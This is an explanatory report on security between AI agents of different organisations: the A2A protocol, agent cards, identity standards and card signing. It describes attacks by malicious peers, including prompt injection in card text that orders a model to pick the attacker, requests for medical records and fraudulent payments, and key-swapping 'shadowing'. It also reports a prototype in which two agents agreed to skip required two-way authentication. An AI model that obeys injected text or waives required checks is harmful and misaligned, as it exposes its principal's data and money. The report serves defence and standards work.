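# Untrusted and malicious agents across organisations: unauthorised data requests, harmful actions and false capability claims

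## How agents of different organisations work together, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is software in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with tools such as a web search, a database or a payment system, and observing the result. Each agent has a *principal*, the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for what it does. Companies mostly run agents for their own staff and customers, but an agent can also look up another company's agent, hand it part of a job and take back the result. The two companies may never have dealt with each other before, and neither can inspect the model, instructions or data behind the other's agent. This creates a security problem, because a *peer agent*, meaning one that another organisation runs and that is closed to inspection in this way, may misstate what it can do, ask for data it should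 not have, or persuade the other agent to take a harmful action.

Agents from different organisations have only recently begun working together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, draws on conversations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and agent startups in mid-2026. They said that companies have many agents but rarely connect them on purpose, even internally. Agents can also meet without the company planning it. For example, a customer can send a personal AI assistant to a service desk built for humans, which puts an unknown agent in the company's system, whether or not anyone there has noticed.

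Organisations that plan for their agents to work together can use an open standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June; version 1.0 followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for software builders. But few providers openly publish the file by which A2A agents announce themselves. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 hosts belonging to companies that offer software interfaces and found 65 providers publishing one. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 such files. Both searches miss partners who exchange these files privately. Researchers have studied attacks on the few openly listed agents mainly in controlled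 tests.

### One encounter, from card to result

In an invented example, a motor insurer's claims agent needs a repair estimate for a customer who has reported a collision and uploaded photographs of the car. The insurer's usual assessors are overloaded after a hailstorm, so the claims agent looks for outside help and hires a damage-assessment agent. In A2A terms, the claims agent is the *client agent*, which looks for help and hands over a task, and the damage-assessment agent is the *remote agent*, which offers a service and receives the task.

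1. The claims agent finds an *agent card*, a machine-readable file in which a provider states its agent's name, skills, address and login methods. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* it can fetch the card from a fixed path on the provider's own domain, query a curated catalogue, or use a card that someone configured beforehand. There is no standard catalogue, as Ghumare notes in the guide's second part, so a company with many agents has to build or buy an index.
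2. It reads the card. Ordinary software handles the structured parts, such as the address. The free text goes into the context window of the claims agent's language model, which is the text the model has in front of it while it reasons.
3. It chooses. A2A has no fixed vocabulary for skills, so matching a task to an agent comes down to a model's judgement or to a routing table that the company wrote itself. No human need look at the card before the agent acts on it.
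4. It sends the task: a message with the photographs and a request for an estimate. The remote agent normally opens a task with its own identifier and reports its state as the work proceeds.
5. It receives the result, which A2A calls an artifact (here, the estimate), and the remote agent marks the task as completed.

In step four, the remote agent can pause the task by setting its state to "input required" to ask for more information, or to "authorisation required" to ask for a credential or a human approval. This matters for security because the remote agent is now making requests of the agent that gave it the task. Both pauses have legitimate uses. A flight-booking agent has to ask where the traveller wants to go, and an agent should ask before deleting something. Pausing for authorisation does not itself grant any permission, and an approval given during one pause does not automatically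 cover later messages on the same task.

The insurer sees only the remote agent's card, messages, task states and artifact. It cannot see the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A2A was designed this way so that companies can cooperate without opening their systems to each other. However, this means the remote agent itself reports that a task is "completed", and no step in the protocol checks the quality of the estimate.

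### What a card contains

In version 1.0, a card has 14 fields, eight of which are required. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list the same eight required fields as Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data definitions.

| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| name | yes | What the provider calls the agent |
| description | yes | What the agent is for, in free text |
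| supportedInterfaces | yes | Addresses for requests, with message format and protocol version |
| version | yes | Version of the agent |
| capabilities | yes | Protocol features, such as live updates on a task |
| defaultInputModes | yes | Types of content the agent accepts |
| defaultOutputModes | yes | Types of content it returns |
| skills | yes | A list of abilities, each with a name, description and keywords |
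| provider | no | Name and website of the organisation behind the agent |
| documentationUrl | no | Link to further documentation |
| securitySchemes | no | Login methods on offer |
| securityRequirements | no | Login methods a caller must use |
| signatures | no | Digital signatures over the card |
| iconUrl | no | Link to a picture |

A provider states what its agent can do, its *capability claim*, mostly under "skills" and in the description. The "capabilities" field, despite its name, covers technical features of the connection. A skill entry consists of prose, some keywords and perhaps a few sample requests. Google Cloud's reference describes skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at", but none of the 14 fields is reserved for evidence of how well it performs.

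A card is valid even if the provider leaves out its own name, its login methods and any signature. An operator must check each incoming request against the login requirements on its own card, but if the card declares none, there is little to check.

### Three settings, and what control goes missing

How much a company can do about a misbehaving outside agent depends on which rules bind the other side. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents are sure to share.

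Under *singular governance*, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions, controls the channel between agents, and can test the whole system before release. Agents still misread each other, and an error early in a chain tends to spread to later agents, but the organisation has access to every part of the system when it needs to fix a problem.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under rules that the members negotiate or a platform owner sets. Something close to this already exists. The firm Pactum runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, although people still respond on the supplier side. In a shared environment, a company can see and control less than it could if all the agents were its own. It cannot inspect the other agent's design, configuration or current state. Its logs and login systems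 cover only its own side, so working out what went wrong takes records from both. It cannot test the combined system without the other organisations. Once it has shared data or made a commitment, reversing that depends on the other party's cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which work more slowly than the agents do.

The agreement partly makes up for this. Members can share a vocabulary and message formats, run joint tests, keep a common log, build a cooling-off period into large deals and name an arbitrator. A platform owner can suspend a member.

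*Open environments* have no common authority to vouch for newcomers, issue identities that everyone must use, or compel a provider to disclose anything. A company may not know which principal a counterparty represents, or even whether the counterparty is an AI agent. It also cannot tell a misunderstanding from an attack. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend treating any counterparty as potentially hostile, however cooperative it looks at first, because an adversary can easily fake good conduct over a few exchanges. A company that still goes ahead can restrict its own agent until an attacker would gain little by deceiving it, but this makes the agent much less useful. Alternatively, it can give the agent broad freedom and rely on voluntary standards, identity registries and reputation systems, though these are still largely immature and attackers can sign up to them too.

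The boundary between these settings depends more on deployment choices than on technology. If the insurer hires its assessor through an industry marketplace with membership terms and a disputes procedure, it is in the federated setting. If its claims agent instead fetches a card from a stranger's domain, the insurer is in the open setting, even though the software may be identical.

### Signatures, identity, permission and truth

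Most proposals for making such encounters safer rely on digital signatures. A signer holds two matched keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. Software computes a short string, the signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message. The check fails if the message has changed at all or if a different private key made the signature. Computing the private key from the public one would take, as far as anyone knows, more computing power than exists. A valid signature therefore shows which key made it and that the message hasn't changed since. It does not show that the message is true or who holds the key, which somebody has to establish separately.

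A lot of confusion about agent security comes from treating an answer to one of three separate questions as an answer to all of them. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request, *authorisation* establishes whether that party may have what it requests, and *truthfulness* concerns whether the party's statements are true. For example, a hospital doctor's badge shows who is at the door of the records room, but not whether that doctor may open a particular patient's file or whether the doctor's diagnosis is right.

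A2A treats the three very unequally. For authentication the specification has firm rules: the operator of a remote agent must authenticate every request, and a client agent should check the certificate of the server it connects to. Authorisation it leaves to each operator's own policies. For truthfulness it has no procedure at all. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues make the point about cards in particular: a legitimate provider can publish a correctly signed card that still contains deceptive claims, or instructions aimed at the model that reads it. (How a client checks the signature on a card, and what it learns from doing so, needs a closer look of its own.)

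### What a bad peer can and cannot do

The danger considered here comes from the other agent in a conversation, through the ordinary channel, which is a narrower subject than the security of agent protocols as a whole. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known threats to A2A and three other protocols into attacks on authentication and access control, the supply chain, and reliable operation. Someone who tampers with a software library that an agent depends on is a real danger, but is outside this scope because they are not the agent it is communicating with.

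A peer can be malicious from the start if its operator registers a domain and publishes a card solely to deceive, which costs little and requires no break-in. An attacker can also take over a legitimate provider and replace its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues rate this as more severe because the attacker inherits the trust the provider had earned, including its place on approved lists and its record of past vetting.

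Another organisation's agent can also misdescribe its abilities without anyone intending to deceive, because language models make up answers and frequently misstate how confident they are. Security papers tend to leave this case out because it involves no attacker, but the company relying on the agent may lose just as much. Two companies can also use a field called "authorised" to mean different things, so their agents can misunderstand each other even though each correctly follows its own company's definition.

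A malicious agent can write anything in the free text of its agent card while keeping to the required format. It can send any message at any point in a task and return any artifact. It can also reject a task, delay it or let it fail. It can register under many names to pass as many independent agents (a Sybil attack), or behave well for months and then cheat when the stakes are highest. Either side of the exchange can be malicious. A client agent can ask a remote agent for another customer's records, and a remote agent can ask its client for more data than the task requires.

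A malicious agent's most distinctive weapon is *prompt injection*, text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It can work because instructions from the principal and material from outside reach the model in the same stream of text, with no hard barrier between them. A person would be suspicious of a skill description that ends with an order to ignore other candidates and pick this agent, but a model may comply. Attempts are common where agents read each other's writing. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. How often such attempts succeed depends heavily on the model, the task and the defences.

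Threat models usually assume that a peer cannot change the other agent's model or rewrite the instructions that agent's principal gave it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, for example, trust the client agent and the machine it runs on, and treat only the incoming card as suspect. Threat models also usually assume that a peer cannot forge a signature that needs somebody else's private key. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they rule out less than they seem to. Injection can steer a model without altering it, and an attacker who has stolen a private key can produce genuine signatures.

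### The insurer's case goes wrong

The claims agent fetches a card from a domain it has never dealt with. The provider states under "skills" that its agent prices collision, hail and flood damage from photographs to within 3 per cent of the final repair bill. No other candidate offers anything as good, so the claims agent hires it. In fact, the hired agent prices hail dents tolerably well but cannot estimate the cost of repairing a bent frame.

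Shortly after the photographs arrive, the remote agent sets the task to "input required" and writes that it needs the claimant's medical history to finish the assessment. The insurer holds those records because the claimant was hurt in the collision, and the claims agent can open them. The request sounds partly reasonable, since injuries are some evidence of the force of an impact.

Then the estimate comes back. According to an attached note, the repair shop will hold a place only if the insurer releases a $4,000 deposit today to the account listed. The claims agent has access to the payment system because paying claims is part of its job.

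These are three separate failures. The peer won the work with a *false capability claim*. Its *unauthorised data request* sought information that a car-repair estimate does not need and that it had no right to. Its *harmful action request* was an attempt to use the claims agent's authority over the insurer's money. A check that stops one of these failures can miss the others. Even if the insurer had verified the peer's identity beyond doubt, the estimate would have been just as bad.

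The damage also differs in how easily it can be undone. The insurer can commission another estimate if somebody notices that the first is poor. It may recover the deposit if the bank cooperates, but it cannot undo the disclosure of the medical history.

The case is hard for the insurer to handle because all three kinds of peer could have sent exactly the same messages. A fraudster would send them, and so would an attacker who had taken over a respectable assessment firm the week before. An honest agent might also send them if its developers first built it for injury claims, where asking for medical records is routine, and its earlier customers always wanted the repair booked immediately.

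## Proving who an agent is and whom it acts for

Before the insurer's claims agent sends any photographs, it and the assessment firm can each check whom they are dealing with. Identifying an agent involves four questions: which organisation runs it, which running copy is making the request, which model and software that copy uses, and which principal it acts for.

The company that runs an agent, the company that supplies its model and the organisation it acts for can all be different. Suppose the insurer rents its claims agent from a software vendor. The vendor runs the agent, perhaps as several hundred copies on a busy morning, using a model from a third company. If one copy starts sending odd requests, the assessment firm will want to block that copy without cutting off the insurer. If the vendor changes the model overnight, an agent with the same name and address may behave differently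 the next day. To get its bill paid, the firm also needs to know that the agent acts for the insurer.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. It warns that people who confuse these end up with solutions that don't fit their problem. Many companies do not yet make these distinctions. According to figures quoted in the paper, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and the recipient cannot tell apart two agents that share one.

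### Domain certificates and mutual TLS

The commonest way to find out which organisation runs a server is a domain certificate, a signed file that ties an internet domain to a public key. A company called a certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. When the claims agent connects to the assessment firm over TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary websites, roughly the following happens:

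1. The two sides agree on temporary encryption keys for this connection.
2. The server sends its certificate.
3. The claims agent's software checks the authority's signature, the expiry date, and whether the domain in the certificate is the one it meant to reach.
4. The server signs a record of the exchange so far with its private key. Someone who has merely copied the certificate cannot do this.

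In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. In *mutual TLS*, the client also presents a certificate and signs the exchange, so the assessment firm learns who is calling.

A basic domain certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain. A fraudster who registers a domain name one letter away from a well-known assessor's can get a valid certificate for it.

Inside a company, mutual TLS can also identify which running copy of an agent is connecting. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, gives each process an identifier within a named *trust domain*, which is the set of machines and programs under one issuer. Otsuka and colleagues describe how SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, decides which processes get a certificate. A helper program on each machine checks which user account the requesting process runs under, which packaged software it was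 started from, and which cloud machine it is on. It issues a certificate only if these details match an entry that the operator registered beforehand, so a rogue program on the same machine cannot get the claims agent's identity just by requesting it. The certificates expire quickly and the system renews them automatically. The company Block already runs this kind of set-up in production.

Between companies, however, agents rarely connect to each other directly. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, describes how proxies, gateways and load balancers end one TLS connection and open another. The agent's certificate therefore reaches only the first of these. The draft proposes that the agent sign the request as well as the connection,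 by attaching a short-lived token signed with its private key. The token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time and a one-off identifier. Gateways can pass it along intact, but an eavesdropper at one of them could also capture it and send it again, so the recipient has to check all three details each time.

### Login tokens and OpenID Connect for Agents

A certificate identifies a domain or a process, but normally not the principal, the user or system an agent acts for. Login tokens can identify the principal. OpenID Connect is a widely used system for logging in to one site with an account from another. An *authorisation server* checks who the user is and issues an ID token, a signed set of statements called claims, which the other site accepts. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard under which a server issues access tokens that let a program use a service on somebody's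 behalf. Under the IETF draft, an access token carries the identifiers of the agent and its principal in separate fields. The service can therefore identify both, which it could not do if the agent logged in as the user.

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes extending the ID token with claims about the agent itself. Despite its version number, this is one author's proposal. A login would go like this:

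1. The provider registers its agent with an authorisation server, stating who provides it, which models it supports, what it can do and what evidence it can offer about itself.
2. The agent asks to log in and requests the agent-specific claims.
3. The server authenticates the agent and issues an ID token. Required claims include the agent's type, model, provider and instance identifier, and the party that most recently delegated authority to it.
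4. The recipient checks the server's signature and then the agent claims, including any limits on what the agent may do.

On paper this answers all four questions, but some of the answers are much better supported than others. The model's name is a required claim, but evidence for it is only recommended. Without evidence, the recipient has to rely on what the provider told the server at registration. If evidence is supplied, the recipient can compare signed measurements of the agent's software against known good values, and check a fresh random number to rule out a replay of old evidence. Even this may not establish which model is in use, because many agents call a model on another company's servers. Measuring the agent's own machine shows which code makes the call, but not which model answers it.

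Delegation can also obscure who the principal is. Suppose a claims handler gives a job to the claims agent, which hires the damage-assessment agent, which asks a third firm's agent to price the paint. The paint agent's token must name the damage-assessment agent, as the latest party to delegate, but the full chain back to the insurer is optional. If the token includes the chain, the recipient checks that the steps are in chronological order, that each party passing on authority is the one that received it in the previous step, and that the permissions never widen. It must also confirm that it trusts each server that vouched for a step. Nagabhushanaradhya mentions this last check only briefly in a list of rules, but it is the hardest of them, because the paint firm may never have heard of the insurer's server.

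### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

The methods so far depend on a standing authority to issue and renew an agent's identity. A *decentralised identifier* (DID) is one that an agent or its operator creates for itself. It points to a public document listing the agent's current public keys, and the agent proves the identifier is its own by signing with the matching private key. The agent or its operator can replace a key without anyone's permission. But the document contains no name or other personal details, so a DID alone shows only that the same key holder has returned.

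*Verifiable credentials* supply the missing facts. A credential is a statement about a subject, in this case the agent, signed by an issuer. The agent keeps the credential in a digital wallet and shows it when needed. Whoever receives it can check the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer.

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) built a working prototype of this, with two domains representing two organisations. Each domain had two agents and used a different toolkit to build them, and the domains communicated over A2A. The public documents were stored on a ledger, a shared database designed so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. The procedure had three stages.

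1. *Deployment.* The program that starts a domain's agents gives each new one a basic credential, which states little more than that it is an agent. The agent also has its own DID and a wallet for its private key.
2. *Issue of credentials within the domain.* The new agent contacts an agent whose job is to issue credentials. Each proves that it controls its DID and shows a credential to the other. The issuing agent then signs a richer credential, which can state the new agent's role, abilities or permissions.
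3. *Mutual authentication across domains.* Two agents from different domains each present a rich credential, signed over with their own key. Each looks up the other agent's keys and the issuer's keys on the ledger, checks both signatures, and decides whether to trust the issuer.

The basic credential is useless at the third stage, because the keys needed to check it are available only inside the domain that issued it.

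The team put the language model in charge of the exchange. Separate tools did the cryptography, while the model followed a plain-language description of the steps, decided what to send next, and passed credentials between the tools and the other agent. The team chose this design because a credential can include free text or images, which a language model can interpret but a fixed program can't. Using free text also means two organisations don't have to agree on a common format first.

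They ran the issuing procedure 100 times in each domain with each of several OpenAI models, and the cross-domain login ten times per model. With GPT-4.1, the cross-domain login and issuing in one of the domains succeeded in nearly all runs. Issuing in the other domain had a low completion rate, even though the instructions were largely the same, partly because of how that toolkit connected the model to its tools. Some agents lost track of data they had already received, or waited indefinitely for a message that never came. Others dropped or misspelled a field when copying a credential, so the signature no longer matched. The process was also slow: ledger lookups and cryptography took under 1 per cent of the total time, and most of the rest went on calls to the model.

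Most of these failures were safe, in that an honest agent failed to log in. The one unsafe failure involved no attacker and happened while a credential was being issued. One agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that authentication in one direction was good enough to continue, although their instructions required it in both.

One incident in more than 800 runs is weak evidence for estimating a rate, and newer models would probably copy a credential more reliably than the older ones tested. The kind of failure matters more. An ordinary program would have stopped when the check failed, whereas a model can reason its way into an exception or be persuaded by a peer to make one, and a malicious peer would try to persuade it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues planned to move the handling of credentials into ordinary code, leaving the model to decide whether to share a credential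 and to interpret free text. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is stricter about keys and tokens. It forbids giving the model any access to the agent's credentials, since injected text could get the model to disclose or misuse them.

The methods answer the four questions to very different degrees:

| Method | Organisation | Running copy | Model and software | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
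| Domain certificate | The domain only | No | No | No |
| SPIFFE certificate with mutual TLS | The trust domain | Yes | Software package, if the operator registered it | No |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | Provider's name | Instance identifier | Model's name, with evidence recommended | Latest delegator, with the full chain optional |
| DID alone | No | Only if each copy has its own key | No | No |
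| DID with verifiable credentials | If an issuer has stated it | If an issuer has stated it | If an issuer has stated it | If an issuer has stated it |

### Why crossing a domain is hard

The insurer issues the credentials used inside its own domain, so it knows how far to trust them. A credential from the assessment firm's issuer may pass the same mathematical check, but the insurer has no particular reason to believe what that issuer signed. A fraudster can also set up an issuer and use it to sign credentials for their own agents. Each side therefore has to trust the other's issuer before the credentials are useful, and cryptography cannot create that trust.

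In the IETF draft, the claims agent first asks an authorisation server in its own domain to exchange its token for a grant meant for the other domain. It then presents this grant to the assessment firm's server, which issues a new token for the firm's services only if it already accepts grants from the first server. A simpler variant uses one identity provider that all the servers trust, but this is usually for a single company signing its staff in to several cloud services.

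Trusting the issuer is not enough either. Otsuka and colleagues note that the receiving side also lacks a shared vocabulary for the permissions in a foreign token and cannot verify that a chain of delegation was put together legitimately.

Settling all this separately between each pair of organisations quickly becomes unmanageable. If each of 150 organisations had to vet the issuers of the other 149, they would have to make 22,350 decisions in total, and revisit some of them whenever an issuer changed hands or lost a key.

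### Central authority, federation or open registry

With a central authority, each organisation would only have to decide whether to trust that authority. The authority could check applicants against company registers, apply one set of rules and withdraw a bad issuer's approval for everybody at once. The European Union's eIDAS regulation is a partial model. It provides a legal framework for supervising issuers of electronic identities and publishing lists of trusted issuers. It covers people and legal entities, and Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues suggest that it could be adapted to the agents acting for them.

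However, one mistake or one stolen signing key would affect everyone who relies on the authority. The authority would also need power over all the participants, and it is hard to see who has that. The US official Doug Cossa said that the government did not yet have a unified system for establishing agents' identity even across its own agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). The prospects look worse internationally. In Otsuka and colleagues' survey of five jurisdictions, governments disagree about what problem such rules are supposed to solve, so harmonising the details would not help much.

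Under federation, a limited group of organisations agrees to accept one another's issuers. An insurance marketplace could do this fairly soon, because it would know its members and could require them to be insured or to answer for their agents' conduct. The OAuth exchange suits federation well because each server needs only a list of the others. But a federation's checks are only as reliable as those of its least careful issuer, and it excludes outsiders. On the day of the hailstorm, the only assessor with spare capacity may not be a member. Two federations that want to deal with each other also face the original problem of deciding whose issuers to accept, though with fewer parties.

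With an open registry, anyone can publish an identifier and its keys without asking permission. A new assessment firm can start work at once, and it can keep the same identifier if it changes its keys or software supplier. Credential issuers can specialise, and a customer who distrusts one can look for a credential from another. An open registry is the best option for dealings between strangers, which a closed membership cannot support. However, a registry entry carries very little information, one party can register any number of identities, and the insurer still has to choose which issuers to trust.

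A registry also doesn't remove the need to trust an operator. The prototype's ledger belonged to the Province of British Columbia, and neither domain helped run or govern it. Another design, the Agent Network Protocol, keeps the public documents on centrally managed web servers, which is more practical but gives up some of the independence that DIDs were meant to provide.

Federation seems the best of the three for a company that wants outside agents to do real work soon, mainly because a member that misbehaves has something to lose. An open registry could supply the identifiers a federation uses, but it can't give the company a reason to believe an unknown issuer. If an agent has only an identifier from such an issuer, the insurer should use it only to recognise the agent next time.

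### Standards in late 2026

The IETF has the most concrete text. Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, wrote a draft that combines existing protocols, chiefly SPIFFE and OAuth, instead of inventing a new one. It explains which to use where. By September 2026 the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own document. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes a finished specification.

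These components are not equally mature. In April, Otsuka and colleagues rated workload identity as ready for production, but OAuth and A2A as only partial solutions for agents. They also noted that the security section of the first IETF draft still read "TODO Security". The July version has a security section, but it mostly refers readers to the security advice in the specifications it combines. Minutes of the working group's June meeting, published by the IETF (2026), describe the authorisation proposal as a "maze of OAuth specs", some of which are not yet standards.

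People in the field disagree about how much is missing. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the IETF draft came about, argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." New proposals kept reinventing token formats that already worked at enormous scale. Otsuka and colleagues believe that the gaps are structural and that more engineering alone will not close them. The first view looks right for agents inside one company, or between companies that have already agreed to trust each other, since the parts exist and Block is using them. It is much less convincing for companies without such an agreement, because no arrangement of SPIFFE and OAuth gives the insurer a reason to trust an issuer it has never heard of.

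The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with the easier case of agents within a company, where the company has more control. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on these internal agents. It leaves "external agents from untrusted sources", the kind the insurer must deal with, out of the first effort. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November. The listing still describes the project as planned.

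NIST has meanwhile published shorter pieces. In *Back to the Future*, an August post that draws on those responses, Fisher (2026) writes that many of the weaknesses in current deployments have plagued identity systems for decades. Booth (2026) followed in October with a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, and its community group on AI and identity published a white paper in October 2025 and is cataloguing threats. In its March response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the fine-grained answers that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

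### A well-identified agent can still do harm

Even a complete set of standards would not protect the insurer from a fraudster who registers a company for the fraud and logs in correctly under its name. Checking identity still helps somewhat, since it gives the insurer a name to block or sue, and having to register a new company for every victim makes fraud more expensive.

Compromise is harder to deal with. An attacker can use a stolen private key or token until the credential expires or somebody revokes it, which is the main argument for credentials that last only minutes or hours. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from this kind of misuse. But an attacker who controls the agent itself doesn't need to steal a key or token. Otsuka and colleagues write that current methods authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity and not its content. A prompt injection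 can redirect an agent just after it has logged in correctly. Because the injection changes neither the packaged software nor the machine, which are what a system like SPIRE inspects, the agent's certificates keep renewing.

Keeping the keys away from the model prevents it from disclosing them, but the software around it will still sign whatever requests the model sends. The IETF draft recommends that organisations notify each other when they detect a compromise, so that recipients stop accepting the agent's tokens. Until someone detects the compromise, a request for the claimant's medical history from a hijacked assessment agent would reach the insurer with a valid certificate, a fresh token and the right company's name on it.

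## What a signed agent card proves

When the claims agent fetches a card from the assessment firm's own domain, the domain's certificate gives some assurance that nobody changed the card on the way. If the card comes from a catalogue that copied it months ago, the certificate on that connection belongs to the catalogue and gives no such assurance. A2A therefore lets a provider sign its card, so a client can check the text wherever the copy came from. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, someone who altered a card could send the client's requests to a different server, remove a login requirement or add abilities the agent doesn't have.

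Version 0.3 of A2A added a field for signatures, and version 1.0 defined the exact signing procedure, as Ghumare recounts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes linking agents to legally responsible persons, cites the specification as of 2 November 2026, when signing was still optional.

### How a provider signs a card and a client checks it

The procedure combines two existing internet standards. RFC 8785 defines one fixed way of writing out a file in JSON, the text format that cards use. The result is the file's *canonical form*. RFC 7515 defines JSON Web Signature, a standard format for signatures. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the provider's software takes these steps:

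1. It leaves out the "signatures" field, since a signature cannot cover itself.
2. It decides which empty fields to keep. A required field always stays, and so does an optional one that the provider deliberately set. Other fields that hold only a default value, such as an empty list of extensions, go.
3. It puts what remains into canonical form by sorting the field names, writing numbers and text in one fixed way and removing unnecessary spaces.
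4. It writes a short header with the signing algorithm and an identifier for the key. The header can also include a web address where clients can fetch the public key.
5. It encodes the header and the canonical card as plain characters, joins them with a dot and signs the result with the private key.
6. It adds the encoded header and the signature to the card's "signatures" field.

The canonical form matters because a signature check works on exact bytes, and the same content can be written in JSON in many ways. Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for A2A, gives the example of Rust and Python, whose standard tools can write the same card's fields in different orders. Without step three, a genuine card could fail the check because the client used different software from the signer.

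Step two is easier to get wrong. If a provider explicitly sets the optional field "streaming" to false, the full rule requires keeping it, even though false is the default value. But the specification's shorter instructions for signing and checking only mention removing default values. A programmer who follows those alone could drop the field and reject a genuine card.

The client's check mostly repeats the provider's work:

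1. The client picks a signature and reads the key identifier in its header.
2. It gets the matching public key, either from the address in the header or from its own store of trusted keys.
3. It applies the first three signing steps to the card it received.
4. It checks the signature against the header and the resulting text.

Since the signature covers the header too, nobody can swap the algorithm or the key's address without causing the check to fail.

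### A worked example with one altered skill

Suppose the assessment firm is called Dent Check and publishes an honest card. Cut down to two fields, the card's canonical form is:

```
{"name":"Dent Check","skills":[{"description":"Prices hail damage to within 30%","id":"hail"}]}
```

A real signature starts from a *hash*, a number that software computes from the text. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to find two texts that give the same one. To keep the arithmetic short, this example ignores the header and uses the number of characters in the text, 95, as the hash.

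Dent Check signs with RSA, a widely used signature method that A2A also permits. Its public key is the pair of numbers 143 and 7, and its private key is 103. The signature is the remainder when 95¹⁰³ is divided by 143:

95¹⁰³ mod 143 = 134

The claims agent receives the card and the signature, 134. It reverses the calculation with the public key:

134⁷ mod 143 = 95

The text has 95 characters, so the check passes.

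If the operator of a catalogue changes "30%" to "3%" to make the listing more attractive, the text has 94 characters but the signature still gives 95, so the check fails. The operator cannot compute the right signature for 94 without the private key. Anyone could work out the private key in this example, because 143 is easy to factor into 11 × 13, but the equivalent number in a real RSA key has more than 600 digits.

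SHA-256 would detect a change from "30%" to "10%", but counting characters would not. But if Dent Check itself had written "3%" before signing, either check would pass.

### Why the card's author should not choose the key

The arithmetic establishes that the holder of a particular private key signed this text. It doesn't establish who that holder is. In *shadowing*, an attack that Ghumare takes from the security company Palo Alto Networks, a fraudster copies a trusted provider's card and changes only the address to which clients send their work. The old signature no longer matches, but the fraudster can easily replace it:

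1. They generate a new pair of keys.
2. They publish the new public key on their own server.
3. They put that server's address in the header and sign the altered card.

The claims agent fetches the key from the address it was given, and every step of the check succeeds. This shows only that whoever wrote the card also controls the key at that address. The check does not require the key's address to match the firm named on the card. In the specification's sample, the agent and its keys are on different hosts.

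A list of trusted signers stops this attack. If the insurer has already recorded which key Dent Check uses, or where Dent Check publishes its keys, the fraudster's key isn't on the list and the card fails. JACS's *A2A Quickstart*, a guide to another signing toolkit, describes a "strict" setting that requires the signer to be in the client's local store already. A developer adds signers to the store with a command. Someone still has to obtain the right key by a route that the fraudster doesn't control, such as a contract or a marketplace's membership list.

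This is difficult when two agents have had no previous contact. The IETF's *Signature-Keys* (2026), a draft about signed messages in general, separates the question of which key signed a message from the question of why the verifier should trust that key. If the key arrives with the message, the recipient has to find its own reason to trust it. The recipient can also fetch the key from the sender's domain, rely on a third party's statement about it, or follow a chain of certificates. Each gives the recipient a different reason for trust, but with the last two, the recipient has the same difficulty as the insurer did earlier in deciding which issuers to believe.

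If the insurer has no such reason, it can at least store the key from the first encounter and stop if a later card uses a different one. This would detect anyone who later tried to impersonate Dent Check, but not a fraudster at first contact.

Fetching the key can be risky, because the address might point to a machine inside the insurer's own network that an outsider couldn't reach directly. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, advises operators not to blindly follow key addresses from untrusted cards, and to restrict where the checking software can connect.

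### Algorithms, withdrawn keys and old cards

The client also has to decide which algorithms it accepts. The card's author names the algorithm in the header, and the wider family of standards includes the option "none", meaning no signature. A client that accepted any algorithm listed in the header could treat an unsigned card as a signed one. Ghumare's sample code avoids this by accepting only ES256.

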